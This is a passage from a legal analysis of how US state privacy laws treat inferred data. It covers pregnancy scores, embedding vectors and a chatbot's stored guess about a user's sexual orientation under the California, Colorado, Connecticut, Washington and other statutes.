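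If the vector is stored under the customer's account, it is personal data under all three kinds of definition, for the same reason that her purchase history is. In Oregon it is also clearly derived data. California's definition of an inference includes the derivation of "data", so the vector may be an inference too, though a court might want something closer to a conclusion before calling it a profile of her characteristics. The company has not looked for the pregnancy, but that matters more to whether the vector is sensitive data.

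The law may still cover the vector even if her name is removed. In California and Oregon, information is de-identified only if nobody could reasonably link it to a particular consumer or use it to "infer information about" her (Oregon also accepts patient data de-identified under federal standards). California also requires the business to take reasonable measures against re-identification, commit publicly not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract, so deleting the names column is not enough there.

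The statutes refer to information about a *particular* consumer, so this test should cover a vector without a name only when the vector, or the data kept with it, would let someone single out the customer. Otherwise, someone reading the vector would learn only that one unknown customer was probably pregnant. The word "infer" on its own could make the test much stricter, because a pregnancy can be inferred from the vector with or without a name.

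The reverse case is a guess about a named person based on de-identified or aggregate data. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Bonta left this case open. For example, an insurer might learn from aggregate statistics that many people in one neighborhood smoke, and then mark a customer who lives there as a likely smoker. But the insurer has to use her address to apply the statistic to her, and addresses are on California's list. Almost any guess about a particular person requires at least one fact about that person, so the open question affects fewer guesses than it seems to.

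### Models that can produce a trait on request

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024.

An earlier version of the bill named the "model weights of artificial neural networks", the numbers a model learns in training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data. The bill's author, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan, replied that language models can recite large parts of their training data and in effect compress it, as a zip file does. By this argument, a company that loads customer records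 into a model and sends the model to a buyer should face the same rules as if it had sent a spreadsheet. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the reference to weights with the wording about AI systems.

This compromise left the main question open. Before Newsom signed, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) warned him in a letter that the bill did not define an AI system, which might mean a model alone or a model plus the software around it. The letter also noted the contrary view of Hamburg's data protection authority that language models store no personal data under the GDPR, because training turns text into "abstract mathematical representations" of general patterns. Against this, the letter cited a 2021 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from language models. The two can both be right, since a model may repeat some people's details even though nobody could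 reconstruct its whole training set.

*Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, finds that the drafters were mainly concerned with a system's output. A legislative analysis from August 2024 suggested that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering that output, among other methods. The paper also cites the technology lawyer David Rosenthal, who argues that under European law, a model contains personal data only for users who are likely to ask it about an identifiable person.

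That debate is about details a model has memorized, but a model that infers traits may have memorized nothing about the person. The retailer's model in Case B might give unscented lotion a weight of 1.4 for every customer, which isn't information about any one of them. The model produces personal information only when someone gives it a particular customer's purchases.

The amendment is better read as not covering such a model. It lists formats in which personal information can exist, but the information must still relate to a particular consumer or household, and a general model does not contain a guess about a customer until it makes one. Read literally, the amendment would cover any model "capable of outputting" a customer's score. But nearly any chatbot can guess the age of any Californian whose messages someone pastes into it, so the literal reading would make nearly every chatbot personal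 information about everyone in the state. The result would change if the company had trained the model to return a customer's score when given only her name, since the model would then work as a store of scores.

### The pregnancy score and the chatbot's note

The pregnancy score in Case B is personal information in California, because the retailer computes it from purchases, which are on the statute's list, and uses it to target coupons. Bonta mentioned pregnancy in a footnote as an example of a sensitive inference that can be especially painful when it is wrong or out of date. In Oregon the score is personal data because it is derived data linked to a named customer. In the other states with comprehensive laws in force, it is almost certainly personal data because the retailer stores it with the customer's name and email address.

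A score of 0.65 is about this customer, though the retailer might argue that it only describes people with similar baskets. "Likely voter", one of Bonta's examples, is the same kind of statement, and the retailer sends the coupons to her. Low scores count too. An entry of 0.03 is a prediction that a customer is not pregnant, so the law also covers accounts that never receive a coupon. None of this protects a customer in Chicago, and one in Seattle has to rely on Washington's health data law.

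The chatbot's note in Case C is easier to classify because it is a written statement about one user, stored under his email address. It does not matter that he volunteered the messages or that the note may be false. The note also meets Bonta's condition about profiles, because the chatbot uses it to shape its suggestions. If the company had switched off the notes, the underlying model could still make the same guess whenever someone gave it his messages, but under the narrower reading of the 2024 amendment, the company would not be holding the guess between those uses.

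## Sensitive data: whether "revealing" a trait includes inferring it

The chatbot's note in Case C, that a user is probably gay, is almost certainly personal data wherever a comprehensive privacy law is in force. The user can therefore usually ask to see the note, but its being personal data does not by itself require the company to get his permission before making it. Most states require permission only for sensitive data, which they usually define as "personal data revealing" a listed trait, such as religious beliefs or sexual orientation. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership found in November 2025 that only Colorado had defined "revealing".

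In 2021, Robinson asked in *New State Privacy Laws Impose Higher Restrictions on Processing Sensitive Personal Data* whether data must state a trait explicitly to reveal it, or whether implying it is enough. A magazine had just outed a Catholic priest with location data it bought from Grindr, a dating app used mostly by gay men. Location data does not state anyone's sexual orientation, but the name of the app made it easy to guess.

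Whether "revealing" a trait includes inferring it now has large financial consequences. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), states are starting to ban the sale of some or all sensitive data even when the person consents. New Jersey did so on June 30, 2026. A data broker there faces a $50,000 penalty for each record of sensitive data it sells, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* (2026). A broker that sold guesses about the religion of 1,000 people would risk $50 million in penalties if a guess "reveals" religion, but would face no penalty under that provision if it does not. A state official reportedly said in July that the administration would not enforce the law until legislators fixed its defects.

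There are three plausible readings of "revealing":

- On the narrow reading, data reveals a trait only if it states the trait.
- On the middle reading, data also reveals a trait once the company infers the trait from it.
- On the broad reading, data reveals a trait if anyone could infer the trait from it, whether or not the company tries.

### The narrow reading: data that states the trait

Under the narrow reading, data reveals a trait only if it states the trait directly, as when a customer ticks "Muslim" on a form. A company can apply this reading by searching its records for such fields, without considering what could be inferred from the rest. The wording of other provisions also gives the reading some support. California's definition of personal information mentions inferences, and Washington's health data law mentions information inferred from nonhealth data, so a company can argue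 that legislators say so explicitly when they want to cover inferences.

But the word "revealing" would then add very little. The same definitions list genetic data, biometric data and, in most states, precise location without that word. Legislators could have listed "data on religious beliefs" in the same way. "Revealing" suggests that they also meant data about something else that makes a person's religion known, such as a monthly donation to a synagogue.

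The narrow reading also protects the wrong people, because it would require consent only when a customer discloses a trait herself, such as by ticking a box. That customer already knows what she has disclosed and has chosen to disclose it. A company could still use a model to infer another customer's religion from her receipts without her knowledge or consent.

It does not even clearly exclude the chatbot's note, because the words "probably gay" state a trait. To exclude the note, the company would have to argue that only facts can be revealed, so a guess reveals nothing. The example of a false guess, below, tests that argument.

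### The middle reading: traits the company has inferred

The middle reading follows the ordinary use of "reveal". People say that muddy boots revealed where a suspect had been, although someone had to infer this from the mud. This reading also addresses the problem that Colorado's regulators had in mind. In its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2022), the Colorado Department of Law explained that companies can use personal data to infer sensitive information, "often without a Consumer's knowledge or understanding".

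The reading that includes inference is fairly narrow, because each company controls whether it applies. Under this reading, a grocer with ten years of receipts holds no sensitive data about religion until it sorts its customers by religion.

One objection is that it does too little when data changes hands. Suppose an app sells location records and the buyer uses them to find out who is gay. The app has inferred nothing, and the buyer may be too small for the law to cover. Colorado's law, for example, generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling it. The Grindr example is easier, because almost anyone could learn something about the users' orientation from a list of their names, without a model. A judge could sensibly treat data with such an obvious meaning as revealing, even if the seller never wrote the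 conclusion down.

Another objection is that the middle reading can obstruct efforts to prevent discrimination. A retailer that wants to check whether its discounts disfavor Black customers may have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and it would need consent from everyone it checked. Legislators can solve this with an exception. According to *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* (Kim, 2025), Connecticut did so in 2025 by letting companies use data internally to find or correct bias in profiling, subject to safeguards.

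### The broad reading: traits that someone could infer

The broad reading gives the most protection because it applies before anyone infers a sensitive trait. Under this reading, the law requires a company to treat its records with care before they are stolen or sold. The text allows it if "revealing" means "capable of revealing".

If "revealing" a trait includes inferring it, almost all personal data becomes sensitive. Lamont and Francis quote Solove's warning that "the sensitive data categories can swallow up everything" once algorithms can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Anyone can guess a person's race from a clear photograph, so a photo-sharing site would need consent for every face. Surnames can suggest ethnicity, so New Jersey's ban would cover the sale of nearly any customer list, with a penalty of $50,000 per name.

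Connecticut's statute is especially hard to reconcile with the broad reading. Kim explains that since July 2026 it has covered any company that offers personal data for sale or handles sensitive data, other than data used solely to complete a payment. Other companies are covered only if they handle the data of at least 35,000 consumers. If surnames made a mailing list sensitive data, a corner shop that kept one would be covered and the 35,000 threshold would have almost no effect, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

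A defender of the broad reading could limit it to inferences that someone is reasonably likely to draw. This would exclude many far-fetched cases, but a company would have to follow machine learning research to know whether its records had become sensitive. A log of web visits that nobody could interpret in 2021 might reveal health conditions in 2026 because models had improved, even though the company had changed nothing.

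European law has nonetheless moved in this direction. In *OT* (August 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing the name amounted to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could deduce the declarant's orientation from it. The commission had made no such deduction, so the middle reading would have led to the opposite result.

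An American judge does not have to follow *OT*, though the comparison has some force because the GDPR also protects "data revealing" several of the same traits. Virginia and Colorado enacted their laws in 2021, before the ruling, so their legislators could not have considered it. Even a judge who found *OT* persuasive could decide that ordinary chatbot messages, such as a request for a recipe, reveal nothing about orientation by themselves, whereas a partner's name usually does.

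The middle reading fits the statutes best because it gives effect to the word "revealing," covers guesses that people cannot see, and keeps sensitive data distinct from other personal data.

### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021) protects "personal data revealing" certain traits, and the rules made under it adopt the middle reading. "Revealing" includes "Sensitive Data Inferences", which the rules define as "inferences made by a Controller based on Personal Data", with or without other data, and "used to indicate" one of these traits:

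- race or ethnicity
- religion
- a health condition or diagnosis, whether mental or physical
- sexual orientation or sex life
- citizenship

A controller is the company that decides why and how to process the data. The phrase "used to indicate" does not require the inference to be correct or recorded in any particular form.

The rules give examples that go further than the definition. Precise location data becomes sensitive if a company uses it to infer that someone visited a mosque and, from the visit, the person's religion. The same applies to a visit to a reproductive health clinic, and to web browsing data from which a company infers sexual orientation. In each example, the data used to make the inference is sensitive, as well as the inference itself. A company that infers orientation from a customer's browsing history therefore needs consent to process the history for that purpose, even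 if it deletes the inference after using it. The rules do not specify whether the history becomes ordinary data again once the company stops making the inference.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2022) included an example in which browsing data was sensitive if it "creates a profile that indicates" sexual orientation. The final version of the example does not mention a profile, so a single inference is enough to make the data sensitive.

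The main limit is Colorado's list of sensitive traits. It leaves out age, sex, income, politics and mood, so the store's log in Case A would not contain sensitive data there even if it included shoppers' names. A label of "annoyed" does not describe a mental health condition, though "depressed" might. Data from a known child is sensitive under a separate category, but if a camera estimates that a shopper is nine, it is unclear whether the store knows she is a child. That category stops applying at 13, so an estimate with a margin of error of several years is weak evidence of knowledge if the shopper might be 13, and stronger evidence if she appears to be five.

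Colorado's definition is more likely to help people in other states if it clarifies the statute than if it adds to it. The Department of Law presented its rules as clarifying the statute. If they do, the same phrase in another state's law may well have the same meaning without a rule. A company outside Colorado would answer that regulators needed a rule because they were adding something to the statute. A judge could agree with the company and still find Colorado's reasoning persuasive.

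### California's purpose test

Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information. The California Legislature's *2020 California Code* (2020) exempts information "collected or processed without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer" from this right and treats it like any other personal information.

Colorado's rule makes ordinary data sensitive when a listed trait is inferred from it, while California's provision takes already sensitive data outside the right to limit when there is no purpose to infer traits from it. The footnotes to Stauss's chart in *Categories of Sensitive Data* set out both rules.

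Suppose a California caterer, large enough to be covered by the law, records that a guest keeps kosher and uses the record only to serve her the right meal. She has no right to limit that use. If the caterer also uses the record to guess whether she would give money to a Jewish charity, it is inferring a characteristic and the right applies. The inferred characteristic does not have to be sensitive, so the right would also apply if the caterer used her religion to estimate her income.

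Whether a guess is sensitive information depends on the definition, not the purpose test. The definition uses two phrases. For race, religion and some other traits, it covers information that "reveals" them, which can be read in the same three ways as elsewhere. For health, sex life and sexual orientation, it covers information "collected and analyzed concerning" them. The second phrase fits inference better, because a model analyzes information, and information can concern someone's orientation without proving it. A company could object that it collected recipes and travel plans, not information about orientation. But it also holds the conclusion it drew from them, and Attorney General Bonta's 2022 opinion treats a business's own inferences as information collected about a consumer.

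### Current wording in other states

Connecticut has amended its law repeatedly, and the current text supports both readings of "revealing". The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026), in effect since October 1, covers "data revealing" religious beliefs, sexual orientation and other traits, but does not define "revealing". Elsewhere, it mentions derived data explicitly. It classes genetic and biometric data, and "information derived therefrom", as sensitive, and it requires that people who ask to see their personal data also receive "any inferences about the consumer derived from such personal data".

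A company would argue that legislators left derived information out of the "revealing" clause on purpose, since they mentioned it twice elsewhere. The access right undercuts much of this argument because it lists inferences as part of personal data. If an inference is personal data, a stored guess that someone is Catholic is sensitive as long as it reveals religious beliefs, and the clause doesn't need to mention inferences separately. The biometric clause does need the words "information derived therefrom", because a mood score computed from a face scan is not itself biometric data and would otherwise fall outside the category.

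That biometric clause gives Connecticut residents a protection that residents of most other states lack. Suppose a shop uses face scans both to recognize returning customers and to rate their moods. The scans are biometric data because the shop uses them to identify people, so the mood ratings are sensitive data too, although mood is not a listed trait. The clause would not help the shoppers in Case A, because Connecticut's definition of biometric data requires identification and the store in that case does not identify anyone.

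Maryland also protects data "revealing" listed traits, including national origin and status as transgender or nonbinary, but does not define "revealing." It bans the sale of sensitive data. Amendments that took effect on July 1, 2026 widened the definition of precise location to cover information that places a phone or vehicle, not only a person, within 1,750 feet. The change protects more of the location data commonly used for inferences, but does not settle whether a trait inferred from other data counts as sensitive data.

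New Jersey came closer to having a rule. Its Division of Consumer Affairs proposed regulations under the state's privacy law in June 2025, but did not act on them within the year state law allows. They lapsed on June 2, 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026). Four weeks later, legislators banned the sale of sensitive data but did not define "revealing". In July the Division promised more guidance on the ban.

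Vermont's law gives the middle reading the best support of any enacted in 2026. Downs Rachlin Martin's *The Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* explains that the law's definition of personal data includes "derived data", and that sensitive data includes personal data that "reveals" traits such as religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Together, these provisions cover a derived label that names someone's religion. Oregon's law combines the same two ideas. Oklahoma's new law, by contrast, keeps the older wording, "personal data revealing", as quoted in Mondaq's *Oklahoma Enacts Nation's Twentieth State Comprehensive Privacy Law*. Delaware's amendment, which is not yet in force, names certain inferences.

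Other changes have altered the list of categories rather than the word "revealing". According to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026), Kentucky extended its definition of sensitive data to automated content recognition, which identifies what a television is showing. Viewing habits are useful for inferring religion, health and politics, so listing them protects the data regardless of what anyone infers from it. In Texas, a local group campaigned in 2023 to remove "sexual orientation" from the list. Lamont and Francis report that legislators responded by adding "sexuality", which may be broader. The dispute did not settle whether the category includes inferences.

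### Neural data

California, Colorado and Connecticut all protect neural data, such as a headband's recordings of brain activity. None extends that protection to what a company infers about someone's mental state from other data.

| State | What the company must measure | Treatment of inferences from other data |
|---|---|---|
| California | Central or peripheral nervous system | Expressly excluded |
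| Colorado | Central or peripheral nervous system | Not mentioned |
| Connecticut | Central nervous system only | Not mentioned |

The peripheral nervous system connects the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. A wristband that reads the nerve signals controlling a user's fingers might therefore be collecting neural data under California and Colorado law but not under Connecticut law.

The result is the same in Colorado and Connecticut, even without California's exclusion, because their definitions cover only information "generated" by measuring the nervous system. The camera in Case A measures faces, so its estimate that a shopper is annoyed is not neural data in any of the three states, even if it is as accurate as an estimate from a headband.

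Colorado's protection is also limited because the statute treats neural data as a kind of sensitive "biological data", which it defines as data that a company uses or intends to use for identification. A headband maker that used brain recordings only to estimate its customers' boredom could argue that the recordings are not covered. A customer would reply that the statute expressly includes neural data in biological data, with no further condition. The company has the better argument, because the definition states the identification requirement before it mentions neural data as an example. If the recordings indicated depression, the inference rule would still apply, because a mental health condition is on its list.

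### Four hard examples

The table applies the three readings to four kinds of data, with the last kind divided into two versions.

| Data held by the company | Narrow: it states the trait | Middle: the company inferred the trait | Broad: someone could infer the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of customers' surnames | Not sensitive | Sensitive if the company uses the names to guess ethnicity | Sensitive |
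| Purchases of kosher food | Not sensitive | Sensitive if the company uses them to guess religion | Sensitive |
| A false label, "Jewish" | Disputed | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| "Group 47", built to find gay customers | Not sensitive | Probably sensitive | Sensitive |
| "Group 47", mostly gay by accident | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | Sensitive |

A shop needs its customers' names to deliver parcels. If it also uses software to pick out likely Vietnamese surnames and sends those customers a Lunar New Year offer, it has inferred their ethnic origin. Under Colorado's approach, the names are sensitive data when used this way, but not when used to deliver parcels.

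Kosher purchases are weak evidence of religion, because many common packaged foods carry a kosher label and many of their buyers are not Jewish. A grocer that sends coupons for kosher wine to people who have bought it is predicting what they will drink. If it wishes the same people a happy Rosh Hashanah, it is treating them as Jewish. The purchases are the same in both cases, so only the grocer's use of them can distinguish the two.

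**A false inference.** Reading the law to cover only correct inferences would make it unworkable, although this reading is the company's best argument from the text. If the grocer labels a Methodist customer "Jewish", it might argue that it has revealed nothing about her religion, because in ordinary speech nobody can reveal something untrue. But a company must get consent before it processes sensitive data, when it does not yet know which of its guesses are wrong. In the pregnancy score example with a 2 percent base rate, the retailer flagged 116 customers, of whom 18 were pregnant. If only correct guesses counted, it would need consent from those 18 but could not tell them apart from the other 98.

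The argument that a false inference doesn't reveal a trait would also favor careless companies, since a less accurate model would produce less data that counts as sensitive. Few lawyers would argue that a customer's answer about her religion loses protection because she lied. Colorado's phrase "used to indicate" avoids the problem because a label can indicate a trait even if it is wrong.

A negative inference, such as that someone is not gay, also counts as sensitive for at least some traits. Heterosexuality is a sexual orientation, so a service that sorts its users into "gay" and "straight" has made a sensitive inference about all of them. Health is less clear, because "probably not diabetic" may not describe a health condition.

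**A proxy segment.** Advertisers often ask a platform to find people who resemble their existing customers. Suppose a travel company uploads a list of people who booked Pride cruises, and the platform returns 50,000 similar people under the name "Group 47". If the company chose its list in order to reach gay travelers, it is using the group to indicate sexual orientation, even if nobody uses the word "gay". This is so even though the company could argue, with some truth, that the group indicates an interest in cruises. An investigator could look at the list the company uploaded, the labels used to train the model, and the advertisements the group received.

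The accidental version is harder. A clustering program, which sorts customers by the similarity of their purchases, might produce a group that is 80 percent gay without anyone noticing. Similarly, the vectors described in the previous section may contain the information needed to infer a pregnancy that nobody has looked for. Under the middle reading, neither the group nor the vectors are sensitive, because no one has drawn the inference. Critics can fairly object that this rewards a company for not looking. The broad reading removes that reward, but only by making nearly every customer database sensitive. If a company deliberately avoids learning what its group represents, a judge could instead treat it as if it knew, though none of these definitions expressly provides for that.

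### The chatbot's note in Virginia, Colorado and California

Virginia's law treats personal data "revealing" sexual orientation as sensitive but does not define "revealing." The note is probably sensitive because it names the trait, which qualifies it under the middle and broad readings, and under the narrow one if that is taken literally. The company's only real defense is that a guess reveals nothing. If that defense depended on whether the guess was correct, investigators would have to ask the user about his sexual orientation to learn whether the company had broken a law meant to keep it private. His messages, however, remain ordinary personal data unless Virginia follows Colorado in treating the inputs to a sensitive inference as sensitive.

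Colorado gives the clearest answer. The note is sensitive data, whether or not it is true, because the company inferred it from personal data and uses it to indicate sexual orientation. By analogy with the browsing example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, the messages are also sensitive when the system uses them for this purpose. It does not matter that software made the guess without an employee involved, because the company decides how the software uses his data. The rules require consent for such inferences, with a narrow exception.

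The note is probably sensitive personal information in California too, because the company collected and analyzed his messages and drew a conclusion about his orientation. California also treats the contents of a person's messages as sensitive, but not when the business is the intended recipient, so that category does not cover his messages to the company. The company cannot rely on the purpose test, because its system produced the note by inferring a characteristic.

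California still protects him less than the other two states do. The company can make the note without asking him, and if he finds out about it, he can only tell the company to limit how it uses the note. Even then, California lets a business continue uses that are necessary to provide the service an average customer would expect. The company would argue that people expect a chatbot with a memory to tailor its suggestions, and he could answer that someone asking for a recipe does not expect the chatbot to keep a record of his sexual orientation.

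## Consumer health data: laws that name algorithmic inference

Most comprehensive privacy laws leave judges to decide whether data "revealing" a trait includes an inference about it. The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) answers that question for health by including inferred data in its definition of consumer health data, and it explicitly mentions machine learning.

### What the Washington act covers

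The act defines consumer health data as personal information that a company can reasonably link to a person and that "identifies" the person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. It gives thirteen examples of health status, including diagnoses, surgery, prescribed medication, bodily functions and reproductive health. The thirteenth is information that a company "processes to associate or identify a consumer with" any of the other twelve, if the company derived it from nonhealth information "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

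A pregnancy score attached only to a phone counts even if the company does not know the consumer's name, because personal information includes data tied to a cookie, an IP address or a device number. The guess also counts if it is wrong. A score of 65 percent associates a customer with pregnancy, though a retailer might argue that it does not "identify" her as pregnant.

The definition of "collect" matters just as much because, unlike California's, it includes "infer" and "derive". A company that guesses at someone's health is therefore collecting consumer health data, and it must follow the collection rules before making the guess.

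Unlike most comprehensive laws, the act has no revenue or customer threshold. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington. Collecting includes any processing, so the act may protect an Idaho shopper whom a retailer scores on a computer in Seattle. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Confused About the Washington My Health My Data Act?* (2023) that the act might affect people and companies with little evident connection to the state. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General takes a narrower view of storage, saying in its FAQ, *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy*, that a company that only stores data in Washington is not a regulated entity.

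The act covers little beyond health. A chatbot's note that a Seattle user is probably depressed would be consumer health data. The note in Case C, that the user is probably gay, most likely would not be, because the act defines "sexual health information" as information about seeking or obtaining sexual health services.

### Consent to collect and a signature to sell

A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide something the consumer has asked for. A request for consent must state what kinds of data the company will collect, the specific ways it will use them, who will receive them and how to withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent. The company needs separate consent to share the data with another company, unless sharing is necessary to provide what the consumer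 requested.

To sell the data, a company needs a signed authorization, separate from both consents. The authorization must describe the specific data, name the seller and the buyer, and explain what the buyer will do with the data. It expires after a year, and the company cannot make goods or services conditional on signing it. A retailer that wanted to sell a diaper maker its list of likely pregnant customers would have to tell each woman about the inference, name the diaper maker and get her signature, and repeat this each year it kept selling. Few customers would agree, so the rule probably prevents most sales of inferred health data.

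A breach of the act is automatically a breach of Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce.

### The attorney general's examples

The attorney general's guidance gives examples of what is and isn't consumer health data. A record that someone bought toilet paper or deodorant ordinarily isn't, although the act's list includes bodily functions. An app that tracks a person's digestion or perspiration does collect consumer health data. The guidance also mentions 2012 news reports about a retailer that gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. The score is consumer health data even though the retailer inferred it from nonhealth data.

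The act's list refers to "prescribed medication" in one item and simply to "medication" in another, which left it unclear how the act treats nonprescription medicine. According to Loeb & Loeb's *When Is Medication "Consumer Health Data" Under MHMD?* (2024), the office clarified in May 2024 that a purchase of such medicine counts only if the company draws an inference about the buyer's health from it. For example, a receipt for heartburn tablets that a pharmacy keeps in case of a return is not consumer health data, but it would be if the pharmacy used it to mark the customer as having acid reflux.

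The guidance is less clear about whether the data used to make an inference is itself health data. Under the guidance, nonhealth data is not consumer health data if the company does not process it to link a consumer with a health status. This could imply that purchase records become health data once a company runs them through a pregnancy model. The statute suggests otherwise, because its clause on inferences covers information *derived from* nonhealth information, which describes the model's score rather than the purchase records. Colorado's rules, by contrast, include examples in which the inputs are sensitive too.

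### The objection that almost any purchase suggests a health condition

Businesses complain that the definition has no natural limit. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues in *A Kinder Gentler Consumer Health Data Bill* that nearly anything a company could associate with a consumer's health might count as consumer health data, from supermarket purchases to a fitness club membership, "no matter how the regulated business uses the data". The worry has some basis. Low-salt crackers, for example, hint at high blood pressure, and if a hint were enough, a grocer would need consent to keep its sales records.

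The text of the Washington act mostly settles when it covers inferences from purchases. The clause on inferences applies only when a company processes information to associate or identify a consumer with a health matter, so it does not cover a grocer that uses its records to restock shelves. The bill's history supports this reading. An earlier draft covered any listed health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" and did not mention what the company was doing with it. Legislators added the processing condition before they passed the act.

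The reply does not work for some items on the list. Precise location counts if it "could reasonably indicate" an attempt to get health services or supplies, whatever the company does with it. Precise means accurate to within 1,750 feet, a radius that in a town center can include a clinic, a pharmacy and dozens of restaurants. Biometric data also counts, although the earlier draft covered it only when it related to health. A record of a pregnancy test sale may count without any inference, because "diagnostic testing" is on the list.

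Companies that rely on the guidance also take some risk. The privacy lawyer Mike Hintze points out in *Washington My Health My Data Act* that the guidance is not binding, so a private plaintiff can ask a judge for a broader reading of the law.

### Nevada, Connecticut and Maryland

Nevada's statute defines consumer health data as identifiable information that a company "uses to identify" a consumer's past, present or future health status (Nevada Legislature, 2024). This condition applies to the whole definition, including data the company derives through an algorithm or machine learning. The definition excludes information about shopping habits or interests unless the company uses it to identify a "specific" health status. A record of a pregnancy test sale is therefore not health data until the shop uses it to infer something about the buyer's health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *(Health)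 Data is What (Health) Data Does in Nevada* calls the definition "use-based" and notes that the law covers fewer companies than Washington's.

Nevada's law may protect more of the data behind an inference than Washington's, though it is usually described as the gentler of the two. If a retailer uses purchases of lotion and supplements to work out who is pregnant, those purchases are information that it "uses to identify" health status. The retailer would then need the same consent for the purchase records as for the pregnancy prediction, at least while it uses the records that way. As in Washington, a company needs consent to collect the data, a separate consent to share it and a written authorization to sell it.

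Connecticut and Maryland also have use-based definitions, but neither of their definitions mentions inference.

| State | What makes personal information consumer health data | Does the definition mention inferred data? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | It identifies health status; if inferred, the company must process it to link a consumer with a health matter | Yes |
| Nevada | The company uses it to identify health status | Yes |
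| Connecticut | The company uses it to identify a health condition or diagnosis | No |
| Maryland | The company uses it to identify health status | No |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 743jj* covers "any personal data" used to identify a consumer's health "condition or diagnosis" and expressly includes reproductive or sexual health data, so a pregnancy score would be hard to exclude. The Maryland General Assembly adopted similar wording, with "status" in place of "condition or diagnosis". Neither law has Washington's looser verb "associate", so a company in either state could argue that a guess does not "identify" anything. That argument would be weak for a retailer that mails baby coupons based on its guess, but stronger for a company that gives every customer a vague "wellness" score and does not connect the score with any condition.

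Maryland's wording may have changed since. Sourcepoint's *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban Targeted Food Pricing* (2026), a privacy vendor's blog post from April, reports that the state passed the country's broadest definition of sensitive data inferences.

### New York's second attempt

Governor Hochul vetoed New York's first health privacy bill on December 19, 2025. She objected in her veto memo that the bill's broad definitions created "potentially significant uncertainty about the information subject to regulation" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*).

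Senator Liz Krueger introduced a revised version of the New York State Senate's *New York Health Information Privacy Act* (2026) in February 2026. The bill's list of what counts as health information closely follows Washington's, and its clause on inferences is almost word for word the same. The bill is stricter in other ways. It covers information that a company collects or processes "in connection with" someone's health status, even if the information does not identify that status, and it lists the purchase of any medication, not only prescribed medication. It also bans the sale of health information, even with the consumer's signature.

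Other uses would require the person's authorization or strict necessity for one of a few purposes, which do not include marketing. The bill also forbids discounts that depend on authorization. This makes Case B hard to resolve, because a retailer that sent baby coupons only to customers who had agreed to the score would be giving them a discount that other customers did not get.

According to Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026), the revision widened several exemptions and dropped a penalty of up to 20 percent of a company's New York revenue, leaving a maximum of $15,000 per violation, but it kept the framework businesses had objected to. In a May memo, *S.9269 (Krueger) / A.10357 (Rosenthal)* (2026), The Business Council, a New York business association, opposed the new bill but supported its aim of protecting health information.

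The New York legislature passed the state's Health Information Privacy Act in early June (NYCLU, *State Legislature Passes New York Health Information Privacy Act*, 2026). The governor does not appear to have signed or vetoed it. The ACLU is asking supporters to press for her signature (*Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*).

### The first lawsuit

No court appears to have ruled on whether the Washington act covers a particular inference. The first suit under the act, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, was filed in a federal court in Washington in February 2025. Cassaundra Maxwell alleged that Amazon had collected biometric data and precise location information that could indicate attempts to get health services. Amazon denied the allegations. A spokesperson told News From The States that the company's agreements bar publishers from sending it consumer health data, and that it discards any it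 receives by accident.

The case depends partly on the location clause, which applies based on what the data could indicate, not what the company concluded from it. A ruling for Maxwell on that clause would give businesses more reason to worry about location records. It would do little to clarify how the law treats a retailer's pregnancy score, because the case does not concern inferences from purchases.

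WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) said similar suits might follow, depending on how the court ruled. In May 2025, Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), a page tracking the case, still described lawyers as bracing for the first judicial interpretation of the act. No ruling seems to have been reported since, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a public enforcement action over inferred health data.

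### The pregnancy score in Washington

The retailer in Case B is breaking Washington law unless its customers there have consented. It does business in the state, stores the score under each customer's name and computes it to find out who is pregnant. The attorney general's example is nearly identical.

The retailer must get consent before running the model, because inferring health data counts as collecting it. A score of 0.03 may not be health data, since it does not link the customer to a health condition, but the retailer cannot know which scores will be low until it computes them. It therefore has to ask every member in Washington for consent, although few of them are pregnant. It would do better to ask members whether they want offers for new parents.

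The loyalty program can send offers without guessing who is pregnant. This weakens the company's best defense, which is that members joined to get offers and the pregnancy score is therefore necessary for a service they requested. The terms members accepted when they joined also do not count as consent to the guess.

The retailer may also have broken the act earlier, when it trained the model. Training required data on customers it already knew were pregnant, perhaps because they had set up a baby registry to receive gifts. Their pregnancies were consumer health data from the start, and the act forbids using such data for a purpose missing from the company's health data policy unless the company tells the consumers and gets their consent.

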